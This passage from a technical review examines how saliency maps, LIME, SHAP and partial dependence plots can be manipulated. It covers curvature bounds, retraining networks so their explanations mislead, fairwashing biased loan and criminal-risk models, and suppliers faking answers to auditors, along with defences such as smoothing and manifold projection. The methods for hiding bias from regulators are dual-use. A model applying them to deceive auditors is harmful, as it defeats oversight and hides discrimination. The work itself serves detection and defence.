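$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on the piece. The distance $d_g(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path from $p_0$ to $p$ along the surface, and the constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and on $m$.

The proof first uses the weights and $\beta$ to bound the size of the Hessian. Dividing this bound by the smallest gradient length $m$ bounds the curvature. The gradient turns by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ per unit of distance, so adding up the turning along the path gives the result.

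A nearby image can therefore have a very different map if the surface is strongly curved. The theorem also allows a large change if the path along the surface is much longer than the straight line between the images, as it is for two points on opposite sides of a narrow fold.

### Walking around a circle

The function $g(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is a network with two units that square their inputs. Inputs that give the same output form a circle around the origin. At radius $r$, the gradient has length $2r$ and the Hessian is 2 times the identity matrix, so the circle's curvature is $2/(2r) = 1/r$. Paiton and colleagues tested their method on spheres of radius 0.1, 1 and 10, and it gave $1/r$ to within rounding error.

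A step of 0.05 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the gradient by $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$ radians, or 29 degrees. The same step along a circle of radius 10 turns it by only 0.005 radians, or 0.3 degrees. The output doesn't change in either case. If the walk starts at a point where $x_2 = 0$, the first input initially has all the importance, and the results are:

| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
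| Curvature | 10 | 0.1 |
| Angle by which the gradient turns | 29° | 0.3° |
| Second input's share of the importance, before the step | 0% | 0% |
| Second input's share of the importance, after the step | 35% | 0.5% |
| Length of the gradient | 0.2 | 20 |
| Change in the gradient before normalising | 0.099 | 0.100 |

For the small circle, the theorem's first inequality, which holds for any smooth function and not only softplus, limits the change to $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. Two arrows of length 1 at an angle $\alpha$ differ by $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, so the actual change for an angle of 0.5 radians is 0.495, just below the limit.

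The last two rows of the table show that the Hessian alone does not determine how much a map changes. The Hessian is the same on both circles, and the unnormalised gradient changes by about 0.1 on each. This change is half the gradient's length on the small circle but only 0.5% of it on the large one. At the centre, the gradient is zero and has no direction, so the theorem requires a minimum length $m$.

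In practice, altered images keep the output only approximately constant, so they don't lie on exactly the same surface as the originals. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound that allows for this. The unnormalised gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the two images, where $H^*$ is an upper limit on the Hessian's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the circle example, $H^*$ is 2.83 and the bound is 0.14, compared with an actual change of about 0.1. The bound is the same for both circles because it doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so it is more general than the 2019 theorem but less informative about the map a user sees.

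### Why large images are more exposed

The theorem measures distance over all the inputs together, but people notice changes to individual pixels. A change of 8 on the usual 0 to 255 colour scale is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all $d$ colour values in an image change by that much, the total distance is $0.031\sqrt{d}$, which is 1.7 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one.

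Over such distances, the gradient can turn a long way even on a gently curved surface. With a curvature of 0.1, it can turn by up to 1.2 radians, or 70 degrees, along a path of length 12.2, but by only 10 degrees along a path of length 1.7. The possible turn therefore grows with the square root of the dimension, as in the one-unit model, but this argument avoids that model's flaw. This fits the finding that maps were harder to change for CIFAR-10 images than for the larger ImageNet images, although the comparison assumes equally curved networks, and the two networks in that experiment had different designs.

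### Networks with kinks

The second derivative of ReLU is zero except at its kink, where it is undefined. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that the curvature of a ReLU network's decision boundary is also zero or undefined everywhere. A surface of equal output in such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps where two pieces meet.

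In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues give an example with two units:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

If $x_1$ is positive and larger than the absolute value of $x_2$, both units are active and the output is $\sqrt{2}\,x_1$. The gradient points along $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets all the importance. If $x_2$ rises above $x_1$, the second unit switches off and the gradient turns by 45 degrees. If $x_2$ falls below $-x_1$, the first unit switches off and the gradient turns by 45 degrees the other way. A path that crosses both kinks at constant output therefore turns the gradient by 90 degrees. At an output of 0.01, the part of the path between the kinks is only 0.014 long, so a step slightly longer than that is enough to turn the gradient by 90 degrees.

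A saliency map ignores the sign of each slope, so it gives the two inputs equal importance on both outer pieces. But the split still changes between 100–0 and 50–50 at each kink, and an arbitrarily small change in the inputs can cross a kink.

The theorem for softplus networks gives no useful bound for ReLU networks, because $\beta$ would have to be infinite. The 2020 paper extends the analysis to ReLU networks, where how much the explanation can change depends on the size of the weights and the number of kinks that the path crosses. In practice, softplus is a reasonable substitute for ReLU. Ghorbani and colleagues, and Dombrowski and colleagues, searched for altered images using softplus versions of their networks, and the images they found also worked on the original ReLU networks.

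### Measurements on trained networks

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of decision boundaries in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 50 test images. They found much more extreme curvature in directions where a wrong category was close to the image than in random directions. This may help explain why random noise disturbed saliency maps less than deliberate changes did, since most random directions would miss the strongest curvature. The evidence is indirect because a decision boundary is a surface on which two categories have equal scores, while the theorem concerns surfaces on which one category's score is constant.

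The training method affected the curvature more than the network's architecture or accuracy did. Fragility therefore depends at least partly on how developers train a network, so they may be able to reduce it.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured the change in the normalised gradient directly. For each image, they searched for the small change that altered the gradient's direction most, and subtracted a penalty for any change in the output. A result of 0 means no change, and the maximum of 2 means the gradient points the opposite way. The average was 0.61 (a turn of at least 36 degrees) for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 0.11 (at least 6 degrees) for the transformer ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 results varied widely between images, with a spread of 0.5.

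Pesce and colleagues, by contrast, found a transformer's maps easier to disturb than a convolutional network's. The two results are hard to compare because Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on a small image collection and replaced the transformer's usual smooth units with ReLU. Neither result shows that one type of network generally has more stable explanations.

### Where the theory stops

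The theorem covers only gradient explanations. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and compared the maps before and after, using a correlation that is 1 for maps with the same pattern. For a single network, the average correlation was 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.44 for gradient times input, 0.53 for integrated gradients, 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Curvature alone cannot explain these differences, because the network's curvature was the same throughout. A high correlation under random noise also doesn't make a method safe, since the 2019 experiments steered LRP maps to chosen targets.

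The theory extends partway to integrated gradients. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a bound for a model with one unit, in which curvature again limits the change but with a factor of one half. The half arises because the method averages slopes along a path from a fixed baseline to the image. When the image changes, the baseline stays in place, so the average point on the path moves half as far as the image. This may partly explain why integrated gradients held up better than the plain gradient in several of the experiments. The bound also has a term that does not depend on curvature, because the credits change with the input's distance from the baseline even in a linear model.

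Reducing a network's curvature does not, in general, make explanations based on attention more stable. Attention is the set of weights with which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, and in the usual design these weights must add up to one. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that how much the weights can change depends on how concentrated they can become. The weights can change a great deal if they can settle on a few parts of the input, but only a little if they must stay nearly equal.

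Even for gradients, the theorem gives an upper limit on the change, not a typical value. The limit was nearly exact for the circle because a circle always bends the same way. If a path bends left and then equally far right, the gradient ends up pointing in its original direction, but the limit is as high as if every bend had gone the same way. The limit in terms of the weights is looser still, because it multiplies together the sizes of the weights in every layer. In a fully connected network with 16 layers whose weights each have a size of 10, the largest term is $10^{32}$, whereas two normalised gradients cannot differ by more than 2. Ghorbani and colleagues, who derive a similar limit, warn that such bounds are "rarely tight".

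A high limit therefore does not prove that a map is fragile, let alone that someone can turn it into a picture of their choice. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The theorem is more useful for showing that maps are stable, because a network with low enough curvature is guaranteed to have gradient maps that change little under small input changes that leave its output the same.

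## Can a model be altered so that its explanations mislead on every input?

Someone who builds or supplies a model can alter it so that its explanations mislead on ordinary, unaltered inputs. Altering an image, by contrast, misleads only people who look at the explanation of that image. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. A regulator will inspect the model's explanations for signs of bias, and the developer finds it easier to change the explanations than to remove the bias.

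Researchers have altered models so that saliency maps, LIME, SHAP, and a type of plot that insurance regulators use give misleading explanations, often with little effect on the model's decisions on real data. In most cases, the explanation fails because it depends on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs, and real data doesn't constrain those responses.

### Retraining a network to change its maps

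Heo and colleagues took three image classifiers that were already trained on ImageNet (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and trained them further to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual penalty for misclassifying images, $\mathcal{L}_F$ is small when the explanations look the way the researchers want, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This method adjusts the network's weights, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues had made a similar trade-off by adjusting the pixels of one image. The explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to draw a coarse heatmap.

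The aim of *passive fooling* is to make the maps uninformative. Heo and colleagues tried three versions: highlighting the edges of every image, lowering the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and moving the map's centre of mass. They tested 10,000 images for each combination of network, attribution method and version, and succeeded on more than half in 17 of the 18 combinations. These success rates depend on thresholds they chose. For example, they counted a shift in the centre of mass as a success if it was at least a tenth of the image's diagonal.

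*Active fooling* aims for a specific false explanation. Heo and colleagues made composite images that contained both an elephant and a fire engine, and trained the networks to swap the maps for the two categories. They counted a success if the new map for "elephant" was much closer to the old map for "fire engine" than to the old map for "elephant", and the same the other way round. These are the success rates on 200 test images:

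| Network | Method targeted | "Elephant" map | "Fire engine" map |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VGG19 | LRP | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 70.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Active fooling, which makes maps show a chosen falsehood, almost completely failed on DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues suggest that the network's complexity may matter, and also that their threshold was strict, since some of its maps did change noticeably. Three networks are too few to settle this. Passive fooling, which only makes maps useless, worked on DenseNet121's Grad-CAM maps for 73% to 98% of images, so the network was not resistant in general.

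The networks remained almost as accurate as before. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring category is correct, fell by about 2 percentage points, with a range from 0.2 to 3.1. Top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct category is among the five highest-scoring, fell by about 1 point. Individual predictions may have changed more than these figures suggest, because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes.

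Fooling one attribution method often fooled others too, but not reliably. When Heo and colleagues altered ResNet50 to swap its LRP maps, its Grad-CAM maps swapped in 90.5% and 75.0% of cases, more often than the LRP maps did. But when they altered VGG19 to move its LRP maps to the edges of the image, its Grad-CAM maps moved there in only 0.8% of cases. Targeting Grad-CAM usually affected the other methods less. A regulator who compared two methods would therefore notice only some of these manipulations.

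Retraining might have changed which parts of the image the network uses, in which case the new maps could be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had altered. They disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by the maps and tracked the effect on the prediction. The original maps were about as good a guide to the altered network as to the original one, while the new maps were a worse guide than a random order. The network still relied on much the same parts of the image, so its new maps were unfaithful.

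SmoothGrad was harder to fool, thanks to its averaging. VGG19 lost around 10 points of top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong.

### Shifting the inputs

Some explanations change after a much simpler alteration that needs no retraining. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate. If a neuron originally computes $w \cdot x + b$, they replace $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$, so that

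$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so the predictions and the plain gradient stay the same. Gradient times input changes because it multiplies the same gradient by different input values.

Even an innocent choice of pixel scale can have this effect. The handwritten digits in MNIST are white on a black background. Gradient times input gives no credit to pixels with a value of 0, which are the background if black is 0 and white is 1, but the strokes if black is −1 and white is 0. Kindermans and colleagues compared these two scales on a network that was 98.3% accurate with either. LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also gave different maps for the two scales. Integrated gradients with a black image as its baseline gave the same map for both, because the baseline shifted with the image.

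Kindermans and colleagues then used a faint drawing of a cat as the shift. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline now showed a cat in the explanation of a digit. Pattern attribution did not, because it takes its reference point from how the data vary. A viewer would also see the cat in the shifted image, but the researchers point out that a comparable change in audio or language data would be harder to spot.

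This is weaker evidence of a problem than the retraining experiments, because the two networks receive different numbers and explanations based on those numbers can reasonably differ. The practical risk is that a person looking at a saliency map rarely knows which scale or baseline was used to produce it.

### Slopes that the data leave open

A shift cannot alter the plain gradient, but retraining can. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why retraining can alter it so freely. Most arrangements of pixels look like random noise, and realistic images occupy a thin region called the data manifold. Suppose an input has $D$ numbers but realistic inputs vary in only $d$ independent ways. From any realistic input, $d$ directions lead along the manifold to other realistic inputs, and the remaining $D - d$ lead off it. A model's outputs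 on realistic data determine its slopes along the manifold, but not its slopes away from it.

Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target explanation $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that, for every $x$ on the data manifold,

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(h_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

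where $h(x)$ is the gradient explanation of $\tilde g$. To construct $\tilde g$, they keep the original outputs on the manifold and add a term that is zero there but grows with distance from it, at whatever slope the target requires. They then join these local pieces into one smooth function. The slopes in the $D - d$ directions off the manifold match the target exactly. Only the $d$ slopes along the manifold can be wrong, and if all slopes are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, each adds at most 1 to the sum.

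A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If such images varied in only 30 ways, the average squared error would be at most 0.01. The guarantee is weak for a target that highlights just a few pixels, because the average square of such a target is also tiny. The proof also covers gradient times input and one version of LRP, but not integrated gradients. It shows only that a suitable function exists, not that training a network can find it.

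In practice, Anders and colleagues retrained networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 so that the explanation of every image would show the number 42. The resulting explanations scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the average squared change in the output probabilities was around 0.001. A single altered network gave false explanations under the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, including on test images not used in training. This result is stronger than that of Heo and colleagues because the network's outputs, not just its accuracy, stayed nearly the same.

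Ordinary training doesn't determine the free slopes, so Anders and colleagues regard their values as essentially random even in a network nobody has tampered with. This randomness may account for some of the noise in ordinary saliency maps.

### Two features that always agree

The smallest example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal in every real case. The data then lie on a line in a two-dimensional space, so $D = 2$ and $d = 1$. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make identical predictions on these data. But the gradient of the first is $(1, 0)$, which attributes the prediction entirely to $x_1$, and the gradient of the second is $(0, 1)$, which attributes it entirely to $x_2$.

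There are infinitely many other models with the same predictions. For any number $\lambda$,

$$f_\lambda(x) = x_1 + \lambda\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

equals $x_1$ on the data, because the bracket is zero there. Its gradient is $(1 - \lambda,\; \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the features share the credit equally, and with $\lambda = 11$ the slopes are −10 and 11. The data fix only the sum of the two slopes, which is always 1, because the prediction must rise by 1 when both features rise by 1 together. (Splitting this sum equally is the idea behind a remedy that Anders and colleagues propose.)

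They apply the same trick to a bank that decides on loans using gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 40% of income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. For a man with an income of 1 on the model's scale, gradient times input gives:

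| | Gender | Income | Tax | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

The altered model's credit for gender is still 0.9, but a chart would suggest that only income and tax matter, because their credits are much larger in size. Those two credits almost cancel, so an auditor who added them up would get 0.1 again. The bank cannot remove the credit for gender, because no other feature in the data duplicates gender. With a duplicate, it could reduce that credit to zero, as in the two-feature example.

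### False, or true but irrelevant?

The gradient of $f = x_2$ correctly shows that the model does not use $x_1$, since changing $x_1$ alone would not change the output. But $x_1$ never changes alone in real life. If $x_1$ is an applicant's gender and $x_2$ is a copy of it under another name, both models make the same decision about every applicant. The gradient therefore doesn't show whether the model discriminates, and the bank makes a false claim if it presents the gradient as evidence that gender has no bearing on the decision.

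Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the same choice for Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that SHAP uses to credit features. Calculating them requires the model's expected output when only some features are known. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, while *observational* values account for correlations in the data.

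In the two-feature example, suppose the input is $(1, 1)$ and both features average 0. The interventional credits are 1 and 0 for $f = x_1$, and 0 and 1 for $f = x_2$. The observational credits are ½ for each feature in both models, because each feature determines the other, so the expected output is 1 given $x_1$, $x_2$ or both.

Replacing a feature with its copy does not change the observational values. Their drawback is that a feature can get credit even if the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI still got some credit under the observational values, because it correlates with the features that the model does use, but it got none under the interventional values.

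Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. In a test on loan data, they set applicants' most important features to average values, one feature at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when interventional values determined the order, so interventional values are more useful to an applicant who wants a different answer from this model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, observational values identified more of the 40.

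An auditor looking for discrimination has reason to prefer observational values, because they can reveal that a model relies on a protected feature through other features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor can also find this by checking the correlations directly. Specialists still disagree about which kind to use in general. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, one group of researchers recommends interventional values for almost every use. Another prefers observational values for risk management, because interventional values test the model on combinations of features that never occur.

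### Predictions for people who do not exist

Many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP rely on are unrealistic, so a supplier can build a model that treats them differently from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that made biased decisions on realistic records and harmless ones on artificial records. The explanations rest largely on the artificial records, so they describe the harmless behaviour.

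The biased models were extreme, deciding purely by race or gender. The data covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data, widely used in fairness research), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often race or gender lost first place in the explanation, and how often the altered model agreed with the biased one on real records that the researchers had held back for testing:

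| Data | LIME: lost first place | LIME: same decision | SHAP: lost first place | SHAP: same decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defendants | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. The 100% figure for the communities overstates SHAP's failure, because the altered model no longer made the biased decision in a quarter of those cases. When the harmless behaviour depended on two features instead of one, race lost first place under SHAP for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credit over several, which makes it harder to push race out of first place.

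Models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that both methods "consistently report apparently fair explanations" in this setting. That is a reasonable summary for LIME but too strong for SHAP.

Partial dependence plots have the same weakness, although they describe a model's overall behaviour instead of single decisions. To find the height of the curve for feature $j$ at value $v$, the analyst gives every person in the data that value and averages the model's predictions:

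$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(v,\, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

Here $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for person $i$'s other features, which stay the same. In a car insurance plot, the point for age 20 therefore includes many imaginary 20-year-olds who have held a licence for decades.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, tested such plots on nearly 100,000 French car insurance records. The model predicted the number of claims from 14 features, including the driver's age, which had a correlation of 0.92 with years since getting a licence. They altered the model's predictions for unrealistic combinations of features, which made the plots for age and vehicle value nearly flat while leaving most predictions for real customers unchanged. Making the plots flatter generally meant changing more of the real predictions. They also flattened the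 plots for age and race in the COMPAS data, where no feature had a correlation with age stronger than 0.58.

An altered model can produce misleading plots even when its features are not strongly correlated. In a simulation with six features, where each pair had a correlation of 0.3, the altered model kept 92% of the original predictions. The plot became roughly flat for a feature that mattered and rose for one that had no effect, although neither curve matched its target exactly.

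Regulators rely on these plots. Xin and colleagues report that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, has issued guidance that insurers should submit plots of this kind for certain machine-learning models and be able to explain the relationships the plots show.

A flat plot can also mislead by accident. If a higher age raises the predicted number of claims for half of the customers and lowers it equally for the other half, the average does not change. Drawing a separate curve for each person would reveal this, and it also exposed the manipulation of the COMPAS data. But the analyst had to draw all the curves, because the 10th and 90th percentiles showed much less. Xin and colleagues add that a more careful manipulation might be harder to see.

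### What an auditor can check

These results matter most when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer who is debugging a model with a bank that has to explain a refusal to an applicant who may contest it. The developer has no reason to cheat, but the bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can challenge. Since several explanations are usually defensible, the bank may be able to pick a favourable one without altering the model. An auditor who sees only the bank's explanations therefore learns little about whether its model discriminates.

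Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner does better to test the decisions directly, and that this usually makes the explanation redundant. The manipulations in this section offer little protection against such a test, because they are designed to preserve the model's decisions on real data. One simple measure is the difference between the average predictions for two groups, $A = 0$ and $A = 1$:

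$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 0]\,\big|$$

In the bank example, the original and altered models have exactly the same gap. Huang and Hooker's *When AI Transparency Backfires* similarly advises executives to examine a model's actual outputs for defined groups of customers. But a gap does not show whether it comes from gender itself or from a difference in income, and telling these apart was one reason for wanting an explanation.

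A supplier can also cheat on a direct test by returning false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. Some answers were honest, while others were the model's response to a similar input from the opposite category. The researchers trained detectors to distinguish the honest answers from the false ones. With access only to the predicted category, the detectors had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than guessing. Access to the model's raw score added 8 points on average. The activations of the layer closest to the output added another 6, and those of the layer closest to the input another 5.

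Access to a model's internals helped much less with measuring the gap between groups. In a separate test on 1,650 small classifiers, this access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was large enough. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the outputs, whereas an auditor who doubts an answer needs evidence of how the model produced it. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

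Auditors can also make cheating harder without seeing inside the model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes that the supplier label a large set of cases without knowing which ones the auditor will use. To hide unfairness, the supplier would have to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely.

An auditor with the weights and realistic data can do more, such as compute explanations independently, compare several methods and draw every customer's curve. The weights alone do not reveal tampering. When Heo and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an original and an altered network, their accuracy changed in much the same way. Testing the explanation's faithfulness is more promising. In the DenseNet121 case, an auditor could have found, without seeing the original network, that the parts of the image the map ranked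 highest mattered less to the prediction than parts chosen at random.

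## Can explanations be made harder to manipulate?

Explanations can be made harder to manipulate, but this often makes them less informative. Researchers can smooth an explanation, remove the part that realistic data do not determine, retrain the network, or calculate a guarantee that the explanation will stay stable under small changes to the image. All of these methods have made explanations more stable in tests. There is much less evidence that they make explanations more faithful to the network, and some of the most stable explanation maps show almost nothing about it.

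### Smoothing the explanation

The curvature theorem limits how far a gradient map can turn, and the limit is proportional to $\beta$, the number that sets how closely softplus resembles ReLU. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink. The slope of softplus rises gradually:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

This slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta/4$, which is 25 for $\beta = 100$ and 0.25 for $\beta = 1$. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a low $\beta$ instead of ReLU. The original network still makes the predictions. They found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. On images they had altered to produce a false map, lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map for all six attribution methods they tested.

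In the two-unit ReLU network from earlier, a step slightly longer than 0.014 from a point where the output was 0.01 turned the gradient by 90 degrees. If softplus with $\beta = 1$ replaces ReLU, the same step turns the gradient by only 0.3 degrees. But the replacement also raises the output at that point from 0.01 to about 1.39, so the steadier map describes a noticeably different function.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, has a similar effect. For a single ReLU unit with one input, the slope is 1 if the noisy input is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average slope is the chance that the noisy input is positive. For a certain bell-shaped noise distribution, this chance equals the softplus slope above. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the link only for a network with one layer, but they found that the two methods give similar-looking maps in deeper networks.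 Softplus takes much less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for each of its noisy copies, of which there are typically 10 to 50.

Someone who knows about the smoothing could try to steer the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on 100 images for the plain gradient and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The maps resembled the chosen targets much less than without smoothing, even though the changes to the images were at least as large. Smoothing therefore makes steering harder, but a better search might still succeed.

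In a 2026 comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a ResNet-50 already trained to sort images into ten categories. Its gradient became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping the original network for predictions, but if the smoothed copy can no longer classify images, its maps are poor evidence of how the original does so. In the 2026 comparison, training with softplus from the start largely avoided the problem, with an accuracy of 75%.

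### Keeping only the slopes that the data determine

Smoothing cannot expose the bank that hides its reliance on gender, because the bank's score is linear and its slopes are already the same everywhere. The bank exploits slopes that lead away from the data manifold. Anders and colleagues remove these slopes and keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold. If the perpendicular directions $q_1, \dots, q_d$, each of length 1, span the manifold near an input, the projected gradient is

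$$P\,\nabla g(x), \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^\top$$

When two features are always equal, the only direction along the data is $q = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then get the same explanation:

$$P = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = P\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

So does every other model that makes the same predictions, including the one with slopes of −10 and 11. In the bank example, the altered model's slopes are 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. After projection they are 0.9, 0.086 and 0.034, as they are for the original model, and gender is again clearly the most important feature.

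The bank's manifold is known because tax is always 40% of income, but the manifold for images has to be estimated. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues found the training images closest to each input and fitted a flat surface through them. CIFAR-10 photographs were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, and measured how the rebuilt image moved as those numbers changed. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe doing the same for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

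In these tests, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked similar. Anders and colleagues also trained a network specifically to falsify its projected maps, and found them much harder to control than ordinary maps. The projected maps were less noisy too, as one would expect if ordinary training leaves the removed slopes roughly random.

Projection would not suit every purpose even if the manifold were estimated perfectly. Like observational Shapley values, the result of (0.5, 0.5) credits a feature that the model may never use. It therefore suits an auditor better than an engineer who wants to know which input to repair.

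### Do robust networks have more stable maps?

Developers can also change the network instead of the explanation. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after someone has altered them to cause mistakes. Networks trained this way tend to have clearer saliency maps that show the object's outlines.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation. They measure how closely the image $x$ and the gradient of its score $\Psi$ point in the same direction, which they call alignment:

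$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla \Psi(x)|}{\lVert \nabla \Psi(x) \rVert}$$

For a linear classifier with two categories and no constant term, this alignment equals the distance from the image to the nearest input with a different prediction. For example, an input of $(3, 4)$ has length 5. With weights of $(1, 0)$, the distance and the alignment are both 3. With weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which point in the same direction as the input, both are 5, the highest possible value. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a gradient that looks more like the image.

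The connection between robustness and alignment is looser for real networks. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with varying penalties on large gradients. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness, but on handwritten digits it rose at first and then levelled off. High alignment also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Black pixels with a value of 0 add nothing to the product $x \cdot \nabla\Psi(x)$, even when a missing stroke distinguishes one digit from another.

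Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) also tested the reverse connection in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks to have gradients that matched clear saliency maps, and the networks' predictions became more robust. However, the target maps came from a network that had already undergone adversarial training, so some of its robustness may have carried over. Noack and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because robustness improved further when they used SmoothGrad to make the target maps clearer.

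A saliency map can look clear and still be easy to disrupt. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, searched for image changes that disrupted the saliency maps of digit classifiers. After adversarial training, the maps looked good, but on average only 58.5% of the pixels ranked in the top quarter for importance stayed there, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training. Training against changes to the explanation itself raised that share to more than 80%.

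### Penalising changes in the explanation

*Robust Attribution Regularization* proposes a way to train directly for stable explanations. It adds a penalty to the network's usual error $\ell$ on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$:

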